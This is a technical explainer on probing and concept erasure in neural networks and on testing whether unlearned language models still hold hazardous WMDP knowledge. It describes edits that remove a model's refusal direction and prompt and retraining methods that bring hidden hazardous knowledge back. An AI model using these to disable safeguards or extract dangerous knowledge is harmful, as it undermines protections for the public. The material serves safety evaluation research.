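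### How to word a negative claim

A negative claim should state the probe class, data, layer and detection limit, so that readers know which signals it rules out. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, for example, limits its claim to linear signals strong enough for its test to detect.

The examples below concern a hypothetical attempt to remove information about gender from layer 20 of a language model, tested on biographies of equal numbers of men and women. Signal sizes are relative to the noise, as in the earlier examples.

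A weak claim reports a failure to detect the concept:

Linear probes trained on 1,000 biographies and tested on another 1,000 did not detect gender at the last token of layer 20. Their accuracy was 51.0%, with a 95% upper bound of 53.6%. The same procedure detects planted linear signals at least 80% of the time only when their size is 0.45 or more. The result does not rule out weaker signals or nonlinear encodings.

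A moderate claim adds a margin fixed in advance and a detector sensitive enough to test it:

> Linear probes trained on 100,000 biographies and tested on another 10,000 were 50.4% accurate at the last token of layer 20. The 95% upper bound on accuracy was 51.2%, below the preset margin of 52%. The procedure finds planted linear signals of size 0.08 in these representations 80% of the time. The result applies to linear information at this layer and token position.

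A strong claim covers more kinds of encoding and more of the places where the concept could remain:

> Linear, quadratic and neural-network probes all stayed below the preset margin of 52% at every token position from layer 20 onwards, after correction for the number of tests. The probes were trained on 100,000 biographies and tested on 10,000 from other sources. The full procedure detects planted linear signals of size 0.15 and product codes of size 1 at least 90% of the time. It also detects weakened versions of the original gender signal, and it detects a signal in at most 5% of tests with shuffled labels. The result does not cover more complicated encodings, other kinds of text or a model that receives further training.

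## Does the network still need a concept that was deleted?

A network doesn't necessarily use every concept it represents, and it can sometimes do without a concept it does use. To find out whether a network needs a concept, researchers delete the concept partway through the computation and measure how much worse the network performs. But a large drop in performance may come from damage to other information, and a small one may mean that the deletion was incomplete or that later layers made up for it.

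### Readable, used and needed

Researchers can ask three separate questions about a concept, each with its own test:

- Is it readable? If so, a refitted probe can predict it from the representation.
- Does the network use it? If so, changing the concept in the representation, and nothing else, changes the output.
- Can the network manage without it? If so, performance stays about the same when the concept is unavailable.

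The earlier example of a value written twice, h = (y, y), shows how the answers can differ. Suppose y is +1 or −1 and the next layer reads only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero makes the network fail, even though a refitted probe can still read y from the second.

Suppose that the next layer reads the first coordinate but switches to the second whenever the first is close to zero. The network uses the first coordinate on every ordinary input, since flipping its sign flips the answer. But setting it to zero doesn't change the answer, because the next layer then reads the copy in the second coordinate. So the network may have been using the deleted information even if deleting it has no effect on the answer.

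### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed a behavioural test in *Amnesic Probing*. They took BERT's final vector for each word, used INLP to delete a linguistic property from it, and passed the edited vector to the layer that predicts the word. In one version of the experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any deletion was about 94%.

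The properties included dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word (such as subject or object), and named-entity labels, which mark people, places and organisations. The table shows how deleting each property affected word prediction. The control in the fifth column deletes the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion | Word accuracy with labels restored |
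|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

A probe recognised the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but BERT apparently did not use this information about phrase boundaries, since deleting it did not hurt word prediction at all. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its original training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than random deletion did.

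Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from deleting each property (p = 0.87), although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

The last column of the table shows the results of a second control, in which Elazar and colleagues attached a code for the correct label to each edited vector and retrained the output layer. If this restores accuracy, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. For dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the deletion must have removed other useful information too.

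The labels and the retraining also raise an undamaged model's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, which is why some of the restored accuracies exceed the original 94%. Full recovery would mean reaching about 97% or 98%. The retrained output layer may also learn to rely on whatever the deletion left behind, so retraining it without the labels would be a useful comparison.

### The same test with smaller deletions

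INLP deleted 738 directions from a 768-dimensional vector to remove dependency labels. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test with two methods that need to delete only about as many directions as there are classes. Each cell below gives BERT's word accuracy after the targeted deletion and then after the random control.

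| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean Projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so those results give no evidence that BERT uses those two. With Mean Projection and LEACE, targeted deletion did more damage than random deletion, which did almost none. This suggests that BERT uses all three properties, but much less than one would conclude from the INLP results. Deleting dependency labels lowered performance by 85 points with INLP, 15 with Mean Projection and 7 with LEACE.

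After both edits, a new probe predicted the dependency labels with the same accuracy, 14.3%, so the two methods had removed about the same amount of linear information about the labels. Even the difference between 15 and 7 points is therefore probably due to Mean Projection doing more damage to something else. LEACE also left the vectors closer to the originals.

INLP did poorly partly because the control deleted more dimensions than INLP did. In the version with hidden words, INLP used 738 probe directions to remove dependency labels, but many of them overlapped, so the vectors lost only 425 dimensions. Random directions hardly ever overlap in this sense, so the control deleted 738. The average cosine between the original and edited vectors was 0.50 after INLP and only 0.19 after the control. A fair control would delete the same number of dimensions as INLP.

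The results of restoring the labels support the smaller estimates. For dependency labels, accuracy returned to 87.1% after INLP and to more than 96% after either of the other methods. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, but say that the repeats they tried gave similar results.

When Mean Projection deleted coarse parts of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 88% to 21%, while accuracy on verbs did not change. This difference is expected, because knowing the part of speech narrows the candidates to a few words for a determiner but still leaves thousands for a verb.

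### How much of a task depends on the deleted directions?

Jiang studied the same question in small networks trained on tasks with exact answers. In Parity, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs at every position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In S₃, each input symbol rearranges three objects, and the network outputs which of the six orders they are now in. In Dyck, the network reads brackets and outputs how deeply they are nested, from 0 to 10.

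The experiment covered five architectures: transformers, Mamba and Mamba-2 (which carry a running state from one position to the next), and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Each network had four layers and 128 dimensions. Using four random seeds for each combination of task and architecture gave 60 networks.

Deleting one probe direction almost never removed the answer from the representation. In 58 of the 60 networks, the accuracy of a refitted probe stayed within 0.02 of its starting value. The two exceptions were Mamba networks trained on Parity, and only one of them had a large drop in accuracy.

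Jiang measured the effect on behaviour as a relative drop:

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

A drop of 0 means the deletion did no harm, and a drop of 1 means the network performs at chance. On Parity and S₃, deleting one direction caused drops of 0 to 0.049, which might suggest that the networks hardly used the information the probe had detected. Jiang then ran INLP until linear probes fell to chance or 100 directions had been removed, and deleted the whole subspace.

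| Architecture | Parity: probe accuracy left | Parity: drop | Parity: random drop | S₃: probe accuracy left | S₃: drop | S₃: random drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 65.6% | 0.945 | 0.001 | 19.4% | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Mamba | 51.2% | 0.464 | 0.000 | 22.2% | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| Mamba-2 | 51.7% | 0.972 | 0.000 | 18.4% | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| LSTM | 85.9% | 0.965 | 0.000 | 56.1% | 0.925 | 0.000 |
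| GRU | 64.6% | 0.779 | 0.024 | 34.9% | 0.853 | 0.028 |

In nine of the ten combinations, the drop was between 0.78 and 0.98. Deleting random subspaces of the same size caused a drop of at most 0.039, so the number of dimensions deleted does not alone explain the harm. Jiang concludes that the networks depend on these representations and that the small drops came from deleting too little.

One of Jiang's appendices reports larger drops on Parity from deleting a single direction, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. These are well above the range in the main text, and the paper does not explain the difference. If the appendix figures are right, the refitted probes would still show that deleting one direction left the answer in place, but the claim that such deletions look harmless would be weaker.

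#### What the large drops establish

Many of the erasures were incomplete. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and architecture, at least one network's probe was still above chance when the limit of 100 deleted directions was reached. In the LSTMs trained on Parity, a new probe was still 85.9% accurate after the deletion, yet the networks had lost almost all their ability to do the task. Their output layer relied on the deleted directions and could not use the ones that remained. The result shows that the networks used the deleted directions, but not how they would perform if parity were completely removed. Jiang makes the same objection to deletions of a single direction.

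Where the deletion happens also matters. In eight of the ten combinations in the table, Jiang deleted the subspace after the last layer, where little more than normalisation and the output layer remains. The output layer is linear, so if no linear probe can read parity there, the output layer should fail too, whatever the network did earlier. Because parity was the answer the network had to give, a large drop at this point is close to inevitable.

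The Dyck results are more informative here because the deletions came earlier, so later layers had a chance to recover. After 32 deletions, the drop was 0.83 for transformers and 0.56 to 0.67 for the two kinds of Mamba, while deleting random subspaces caused drops of less than 0.04. The LSTM and GRU results are less clear, since random deletion caused drops of 0.28 and 0.14. At 100 deletions, deleting random subspaces did serious damage in every architecture.

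Jiang also tested two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Even with a limit of 256 deletions, only 4 of 16 erasures brought the probe down to chance. On Parity, the average drops were 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, while deleting random subspaces caused drops of less than 0.03. On Dyck, the drop from random deletions reached 0.42 for Pythia, so much of its 0.92 drop may reflect general damage.

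#### The network that solved the task anyway

One Mamba network trained on Parity is harder to explain. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe was 51.4% accurate, barely better than guessing, but the network still solved the task as well as before.

If the output layer still gave the right answers after the deletion, then some linear rule could probably still read parity, and the new probe failed to find it. The deletion came after the last layer, so no later layer could have rebuilt parity or decoded a nonlinear version of it. The output layer chooses between two answers with a linear rule, and normalising the vector's length does not change the sign of a weighted sum. The right answers are therefore weak evidence that the network did not need parity to be linearly readable.

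Earlier results make this plausible. Sharma and Khattar found that, after LEACE, a ridge probe could read a signal that a gradient-trained probe missed. Alternatively, parity may have affected the length of the vector, and normalisation and a constant term in the output layer could together turn that length into an answer. Jiang does not identify the cause. A simple way to investigate it would be to use the network's own output layer as a probe, with and without normalisation.

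### When deletion damages other information

A deletion can hurt performance by removing information that has nothing to do with the concept. Guerner and colleagues propose four criteria for a clean one:

- Erasure: what remains contains no information about the concept.
- Encapsulation: the deleted part contains all the information about the concept.
- Stability: what remains keeps the other information.
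- Containment: the deleted part contains nothing except the concept.

Guerner and colleagues check whether deleting a concept preserves other information by measuring how much the representation reveals about the next word when the concept's value is already known. For example, if a verb has to be plural, the representation should still help the model choose between "walk" and "go" after number is deleted. They used LEACE to find a single direction for grammatical number in English. This direction contained much of the information about number, and deleting it left most other information intact. They could also control the number of the verb the model produced by changing the component along this direction. The same approach did not give them control over grammatical gender in French.

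Deleting random subspaces of the same dimension gives a baseline for general damage. Sometimes this baseline is higher than the damage from deleting the concept. Jiang found that at 22 of 24 layers in the fine-tuned Mamba model, deleting the probe's direction for Parity did no more harm than deleting a random direction.

Matching the dimension may not be enough, because representations vary far more in some directions than in others. A random direction typically contains only a small share of the variance, while a concept may lie in a direction with much more. Jiang therefore drew 10,000 random directions for each network and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to that of the probe's direction, aiming for a difference of at most 20%. Deleting any one of these reduced performance very little, with average relative drops of at most 0.004, so where deleting the probe's direction did harm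 performance, its variance was not the reason.

Jiang used this control only for single directions. For whole subspaces, Jiang used random subspaces matched only in dimension. A random subspace of 100 out of 128 dimensions contains about 78% of the variance on average, yet deleting one barely hurt performance on Parity. Lost variance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the large drops on that task.

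Checking a direction's variance can also show that a harmless deletion is uninformative. Researchers often train a probe on standardised coordinates, then convert its weights back by dividing each by its coordinate's standard deviation. This gives large weights to coordinates that hardly vary. For the pretrained Mamba model on Parity, the resulting direction had no more variance than a random one. Deleting it lowered performance by 0.02%, but the deletion removed too little to show whether the model uses parity. Jiang does not interpret a single-direction result unless the direction has at least three times the variance of a random one.

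### When an edit uses an inactive pathway

An edit can also change behaviour through a part of the network that normally plays no role. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem in activation patching, which copies activations from one input into the network's computation on another. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", store one component's activation, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

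Researchers can also patch a single direction v of length one. If a and b are the activations on the two inputs, the patched activation is

b' = b + (a·v − b·v)v

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates. The first contains the concept, +1 or −1, but no later layer reads it. Later layers would respond to the second coordinate, but it is always zero. Take a = (1, 0), b = (−1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two coordinates. The formula gives

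b' = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, so the output may change just as it would if the network had read a new value of the concept. This component did not influence the answer in normal operation.

Deleting the same direction causes a similar problem. If the concept is z, deletion turns (z, 0) into (z/2, −z/2). Later layers receive −z/2 from a coordinate that used to be 0. Performance may get worse, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network needed the concept at this point.

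Makelov and colleagues found the effect in a real model. In their task, the model reads a sentence about two people and has to name the right one at the end. They used gradient descent to find a direction inside one layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work indicated that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions are common inside a transformer's feed-forward layers. These layers expand the vector, often to four times its width, and then compress it again, so most directions in the expanded space have no effect on the output. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion.

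The illusion may also explain why researchers can change a fact by editing weights that do not seem to store it, as Hase and colleagues showed. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a small weight edit of this kind, so such an edit could work by creating a new pathway.

Random directions are a poor check, even with matched variance. They rarely combine the two coordinates in the right way, so patching them has little effect and makes the misleading direction stand out. A better test splits the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that does not. A direction that the network really used would keep its effect after the second part was removed. In the example, patching either coordinate alone does not change the output, and neither does patching the whole activation, which turns b into (1, 0).

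### When later layers compensate

Deleting a concept can look harmless even though the network was using it, because the network can compensate. Later layers may copy the concept back from another token position, or a backup component may take over. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Makelov and colleagues, found that some language model components are normally inactive but start to contribute after a researcher disables another component.

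Random controls cannot detect compensation, because random deletions are usually harmless too. Probes refitted at later layers can show that the concept has returned. A backup mechanism is harder to find, because it may produce the right output without restoring the original representation.

Another approach is to replace the concept instead of deleting it, because a backup component may respond to a missing signal but not to a wrong one. In the fine-tuned Mamba model, Jiang took the vector at one position of the second-to-last layer from one input and inserted it while the model processed another input with a different answer. On Parity, this moved the score for the first input's answer 97.5% of the way to its original value. Deleting a single probe direction in the late layers had almost no effect, so no single direction was essential even though the whole vector nearly determined the answer.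 Replacing the whole vector also changes everything else it contains, so this result shows only that something in it matters.

Some deletions are harmless for reasons other than compensation. Jiang measured the effect of deleting the probe's direction at every layer of the pretrained models on Dyck.

| Model | Layer where the probe is most accurate | Drop there | Layer where deletion hurts most | Drop there |
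|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

Layers are numbered from 0, so the probe was most accurate at the last layer of both models. In Mamba, deleting the concept there did almost no harm, even though no later layer could compensate. The last layer probably contained other directions that the output layer could use. The largest drops varied between seeds, with standard deviations of 19 to 20 points, but in every pretrained model Jiang tested on Dyck, they came from deletions at earlier layers than the one where the probe was most accurate. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose the layer for a deletion.

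The table summarises which problems the controls can detect.

| Problem | Random subspace of equal dimension | Random directions of equal variance | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to other information | Measures the harm from any deletion of that size | Measures the harm from losing that much variance | Restore the correct labels and see whether performance returns |
| Inactive pathway | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | Separate the part of the direction that later layers ignore, or patch the whole component |
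| Compensation | Misses it | Misses it, but matching reveals a deletion too small to matter | Refit probes at later layers, or replace the concept instead of deleting it |

### Training can work around a deletion

All these tests keep the network's weights fixed after the edit. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if training continues. They built edits into the weights of five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed d, the direction associated with refusing harmful requests. For three of the models, they applied the deletion formula to every matrix W that writes to the residual stream. For the other two, they used a weaker version whose strength varied between layers.

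The edit reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on general example answers. They estimate that about 0.1% of those answers were refusals. The average refusal rate rose to 61%, and on average the edit lost 69% of its effect. In one model, refusals returned completely.

To find out whether training had simply reversed the edit, they compared the length of dᵀW, the part of the weights that writes along d, at three stages:

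recovery = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

A value of 1 would mean that the weights wrote along d as strongly as before the edit. The average over all 20 training runs was 0.004, and no run exceeded 0.02. Some of those runs barely changed the behaviour, so the average for the runs in which refusals returned is more relevant. It was also low, at 0.010.

Training updates along the direction d were 2.9 times as large as the average for 1,000 random directions. But they were not very similar to the weights the edit had removed (the average cosine was 0.071), so they did not restore the old connections. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models recovered through other pathways, which they did not identify.

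The behaviour returned more after some kinds of training than others. A second procedure, reinforcement learning with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores, left the refusal rate at 7%. The two procedures used different data and settings, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning itself reverses less of such an edit. Another edit, which made answers shorter, also persisted after reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on example answers reversed most of it in two of the five models.

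The original edit suppressed a direction the models used to produce refusals, but it may have left intact their ability to recognise a harmful request. A few examples may then have been enough to connect that ability to the output in a new way. The small new weights along d may also have contributed. Glass and colleagues did not delete d again after fine-tuning. If the refusals disappeared after a second deletion, the models would still be using d, with new connections writing to it; otherwise, they would no longer depend on it.

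## Has an unlearned language model lost the knowledge?

Unlearning means training a language model further so that it loses chosen knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack, while keeping its other abilities. Unlearned models often do badly on questions about that knowledge, but several studies have found that much of it was still in the weights. More favourable results have mostly come from testing how a model responds to particular questions, and a model can fail to answer those correctly even if it still has the facts.

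### What the benchmark measures

A common test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. The Center for AI Safety introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a later edition has 3,668. According to TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* (March 2024), experts listed ways harm could arise in their fields, then wrote questions about the knowledge someone would need to cause it. The questions had to be safe to publish, so they test knowledge close to the dangerous material, not the material itself.

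A high score therefore doesn't show that a model is dangerous. GPT-4 got 82% on the biology questions, although research at the time suggested that it helped would-be bioterrorists no more than the internet did. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI helped create the benchmark, told TIME that a sufficiently low score made it "very likely" that a system was safe. But that follows only if the model scores low because it lacks the knowledge.

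The benchmark came with an unlearning method called CUT, and its researchers also proposed RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU trains a model so that hazardous prompts disturb the activations in some layers, while other prompts produce much the same activations as before. Another approach, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the unwanted text less probable. Most methods also train on harmless text to protect the model's other abilities.

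### Missing from an activation or from the weights

A model's weights stay the same across inputs, while its activations depend on the input. If a model stores the year the World Health Organization was founded, that information is in its weights even while the model is translating a poem. The year affects the activations in a recognisable way only when the input leads the model to retrieve it.

Unlearning can remove a fact from the activations on one question but leave it in the weights. Suppose some layers of a network recall the right answer, and unlearning adds neurons that produce a lot of noise whenever the text is about cybersecurity. Probes on the later layers fail and the model guesses, but the weights that recall the answer have not changed. If a differently worded question does not activate the noisy neurons, the model answers it correctly.

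Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that linear probes read activations and are not powerful enough to detect information in the weights. For example, they note that probes have low accuracy on models treated with the unlearning method RMU, even though other researchers had got such models to reveal hazardous information with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

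Deeb and Roger also define what removal from the weights would mean. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process. Removal is complete if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The correct year is 1948, but the definition also includes a world in which it was 1949 and the training data gave that year. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two worlds. Unlike the mutual information between a representation and the answer, this measure is zero for an untrained network, because the question stays the same and only the answer varies.

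Nobody can train a large model many times in different imaginary worlds, so researchers use more practical tests.

| Test | What it examines | What a negative result shows directly |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of answer letter | Output on one form of question | The model does not choose the right letter |
| Ranking of answer texts | Output probabilities on one form of question | The model does not find the right answer the most probable |
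| Linear probe | Activations at one layer and position | The probe cannot read the answer there |
| Altered prompts | Output on several forms of question | None of those prompts brings out the answer |
| Retraining with held-out facts | Weights | This kind of retraining does not restore access |

If any of these tests succeeds more often than guessing would, the weights contain relevant knowledge, because the question does not supply it. A negative result in the first four rows is much weaker evidence about the weights.

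### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Further training can bring back a suppressed behaviour. When Glass and colleagues fine-tuned models that had stopped refusing harmful requests, the models began refusing again. If knowledge returns after training, the result is ambiguous because the training may have taught the facts again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining an unlearned model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others that can't be inferred from them. Retraining can't teach the held-out facts, but it may reverse a general tendency not to state facts of that kind.

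In the main experiments, they applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with ordinary training on other text. One set of facts gave the years of major events in the twentieth century. Another came from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and a third from WMDP, after the removal of questions that overlapped. Each test used 157 held-out questions. Deeb and Roger measured success by

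recovery rate = accuracy of the retrained unlearned model / accuracy of the retrained original model

where both accuracies are on the held-out facts. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets, when unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other tasks. Stronger unlearning didn't change the picture much. In one experiment with RMU on the historical dates, accuracy on other tasks fell to 25%, yet the model still did well on the held-out dates after retraining.

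The recovery rate makes the results look slightly stronger than they are, because guessing among four answers already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model's accuracy is 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of 53%, but a model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of 42%. Counting only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model would have recovered about 79% of the original's. Most of the knowledge still survived, but these 2024 results come from a fairly small model and don't establish how later methods perform.

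The test also needs facts that are independent of each other. It is hard to apply to a skill such as programming, because practising some parts of the skill helps with the rest.

### Why compare with a model that never learned the facts?

Accuracy on held-out questions could rise because retraining made the model better at multiple-choice questions, or because the retraining facts contained unnoticed clues. Both would also help a model that never learned the facts, so retraining such a model in the same way shows how much of the rise they can explain.

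Deeb and Roger made this comparison with invented people and random birth years. After retraining, a model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones. This is a little above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because it was the best of several results. If an unlearned model had reached 80%, the difference would have had to come from knowledge in its weights.

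Deeb and Roger taught models the birth years by fine-tuning and then applied each unlearning method. Recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. If the original model was close to 100% accurate, the never-trained model's 31.2% corresponds to a recovery rate of about 31%, so models unlearned with those two methods recovered little more than a model that had never learned the birth years. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is superficial and easier to reverse than knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of text. Tests on invented facts may therefore overstate how well an unlearning method works on real ones.

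For knowledge acquired in pretraining, a true comparison model has to be trained from scratch without the relevant text. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained this way to lack knowledge of hazardous biology, as measured by the WMDP benchmark. They substantially resisted acquiring that knowledge during as many as 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats. If an unlearned model regains its WMDP score much sooner under the same training, it probably kept something that these models never had.

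A model may still beat guessing on a test of knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, so the models presumably still did better than chance. The filter may have missed some text, but a large model can also guess forbidden facts from related knowledge, as *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* warns. Anthropic, which has tested a method for keeping dual-use knowledge separable during training, says some of that knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

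Unlearning should therefore aim for the score of a model that was never trained on the hazardous material, which may be well above the 25% expected from random guessing. For example, a model that knows no hazardous biology might get 40% on WMDP by ruling out implausible answers. An unlearned model that scored 25% would be doing worse than that model, which would suggest that unlearning had disrupted its ability to answer.

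### The study of 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, studied public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, November 2026). They compared the neurons of each unlearned model with those of the original and concluded that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

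The Argentine news site Infobae reports that the study covered 23 models and 1,987 WMDP questions about cybersecurity. On the standard test, the models' accuracy had dropped towards chance while their general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer had the highest probability on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

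The standard test has the model choose A, B, C or D. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, some models scored close to 25% on it. To choose the right letter, a model has to recognise the right answer and connect it to its letter. Comparing answer texts removes the second step, so it can detect knowledge that the model no longer connects to a letter.

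The result for the 14 models should be compared with what a never-trained model would score by the same measure, which is probably more than 25% because some of the original model's correct answers were lucky. If the original had the knowledge to answer half of the questions and guessed on the rest, a fifth of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. An unlearned copy that had lost all the knowledge but kept the same guessing habits would repeat those lucky guesses and get a quarter of the other answers right, for a score of 40%. That is still below one half, so the 14 models probably did retain knowledge, but a score only just above one half would be weak evidence.

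Shone and Dunlap also looked for mechanisms, and Infobae describes two. In the models with the best results on the standard test, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed only weakly active on other text. Their activity disrupted the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular kind of input sets off.

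With other methods, including gradient ascent and TAR (which aims to make unlearning resistant to further training), the model still appeared to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. Samanta and colleagues saw something similar in small networks whose output no longer reflected a feature that the representation still contained.

For some models, restoring a small group of neurons to their original state brought back some of the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The restored values came from the original model, so they could have put back erased facts, but the neurons are more likely to have blocked the answers than to have contained them. Only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons were involved, and in the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found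 that making a model get even one fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. 凤凰网 gives a range of 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested.

The study does not show that any of these models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It covered public models, not Anthropic's commercial ones.

### Eight methods, some of them judged robust

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion about some unlearning methods. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, they tested eight methods on WMDP's biology questions, using versions of Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3. They recorded which letter each model wrote and which of the four answer letters it gave the highest probability. They also trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict the correct answer, and repeated the tests with altered prompts.

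The original Zephyr model answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. After unlearning with RMU or with another method called ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), accuracy was about 30%. The two results had different causes. ELM's model gave a valid letter 90% of the time and was usually wrong. RMU's model gave one only 40% of the time, and about 40% of those answers were correct. Jang and colleagues counted every invalid answer as a guess, which gives

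0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%

The average therefore hid the fact that RMU's model did noticeably better than chance whenever it gave a valid letter.

With one of the altered prompts, accuracy after ELM rose to 57.3%. No other method showed a comparable rise, and probes found no meaningful information after RMU. Jang and colleagues judged that RMU and TAR had removed the knowledge robustly and that ELM had only suppressed it. They were more cautious about TAR and three other methods because those models had also become worse at general knowledge, which might explain some of their apparent robustness.

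They also concluded that the answer format was probably not concealing knowledge in unlearned models, since accuracy measured from the written letter closely matched accuracy measured from letter probabilities. However, both measures depend on the model connecting an answer to its letter. A model could retain the answer to every biology question and still give the letter A the highest probability each time. It would score about 25% on both measures, so their agreement would not show whether it had retained the knowledge. Ranking the answer texts instead of the letters would reveal that knowledge.

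The probes partly address this gap because they don't depend on which letter the model chooses. But they can fail if unlearning disrupts the activations on hazardous text, as RMU is designed to do. Deeb and Roger reached the opposite conclusion about RMU because they used retraining to test for knowledge in the weights.

The disagreement about TAR is easier to test. If the model calculates the answer before suppressing it, as Shone and Dunlap's results suggest, a probe on the middle layers should find it. The two studies used different subjects (biology and cybersecurity), so both could be right about TAR.

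Jang and colleagues' conclusions also depend on the prompts they tried. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a later controlled study at Microsoft Research in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested that it had not. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. That maximum may not be typical, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on the questions.

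### Could each test have found knowledge that was there?

The original model is a poor positive control for these tests because its knowledge isn't hidden. A model that has the knowledge but doesn't normally show it is a better control, and all three studies include something close to one.

| Test | Model known to have the knowledge | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Answer letters, original questions | ELM, which reached 57.3% with another prompt | Missed most of it (about 30%) |
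| Linear probe, original questions | The same ELM model | Missed it |
| Ranking of answer texts | Models unlearned with CUT or a method called K-FADE | Found part of it (32% to 47%) |
| Retraining with held-out facts | A model with invented birth years hidden on purpose | Found most of it (83%) |

The ELM model was an accidental control in Jang and colleagues' study. Its success with one prompt shows that the knowledge was in its weights, but neither its answer letters nor the probes revealed that knowledge on the original questions. The same tests could have failed to detect similar knowledge after RMU or TAR, even though the researchers tried several other prompts.

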